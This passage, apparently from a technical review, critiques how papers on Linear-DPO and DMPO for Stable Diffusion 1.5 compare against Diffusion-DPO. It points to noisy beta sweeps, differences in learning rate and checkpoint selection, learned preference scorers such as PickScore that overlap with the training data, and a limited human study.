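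Some of the differences are small enough to be noise. Li and colleagues trained Linear-DPO on a subset of the data with five values of $\bar\beta$. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it scored 0.2132 at 100, 0.2164 at 250, 0.2141 at 500, 0.2157 at 1,000 and 0.2143 at 2,000. If $\bar\beta$ had a real effect, the scores would probably not go up and down like this, and the jumps are about as large as the gap between Diffusion-DPO and plain fine-tuning.

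Even the larger gains have several possible causes. Linear-DPO changes the gradient weight, the multiplier, the reference model and the learning rate. Its learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ is about 500 times what Li and colleagues say existing methods need. DMPO changes the loss and uses a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Both papers select their best checkpoint, and the DMPO paper compares it with Diffusion-DPO's released weights, without a similar selection among Diffusion-DPO checkpoints. Diffusion-DPO changes the images only slightly, so a method could easily beat it just by training more aggressively.

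The scores are also a problem because nearly all of them come from learned models of human preference, and one of these, PickScore, was trained on the Pick-a-Pic data that the image models also learn from. A more fundamental problem is that a preference score measures the reward but not the KL penalty. DPO is supposed to stop at a particular trade-off between the two, and a policy that overshoots it will often score higher. For example, DMPO at $\alpha=0.01$ doubles the reward gap for a pair that 73% of people judge the same way, and that error could look like an improvement on a benchmark.

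In the DMPO study, people made 1,500 judgments on images for 100 prompts and preferred DMPO to every baseline. Using human judges avoids the problem of learned judges, but it doesn't remove the differences in training. The comparison also covered only Stable Diffusion 1.5, where fine-tuning on the winning images already works well.

The Linear-DPO paper reports the most controlled comparison, an experiment that varies the weighting function on a subset of Pick-a-Pic. With all four functions rescaled to a common range, the linear weight gave the best PickScore, followed by the logistic weight and then two asymmetric alternatives. This is some evidence about how strongly training should respond to each pair. The experiment can't show how much using denoising errors in place of log-probabilities worsens the results, because all four versions do this.
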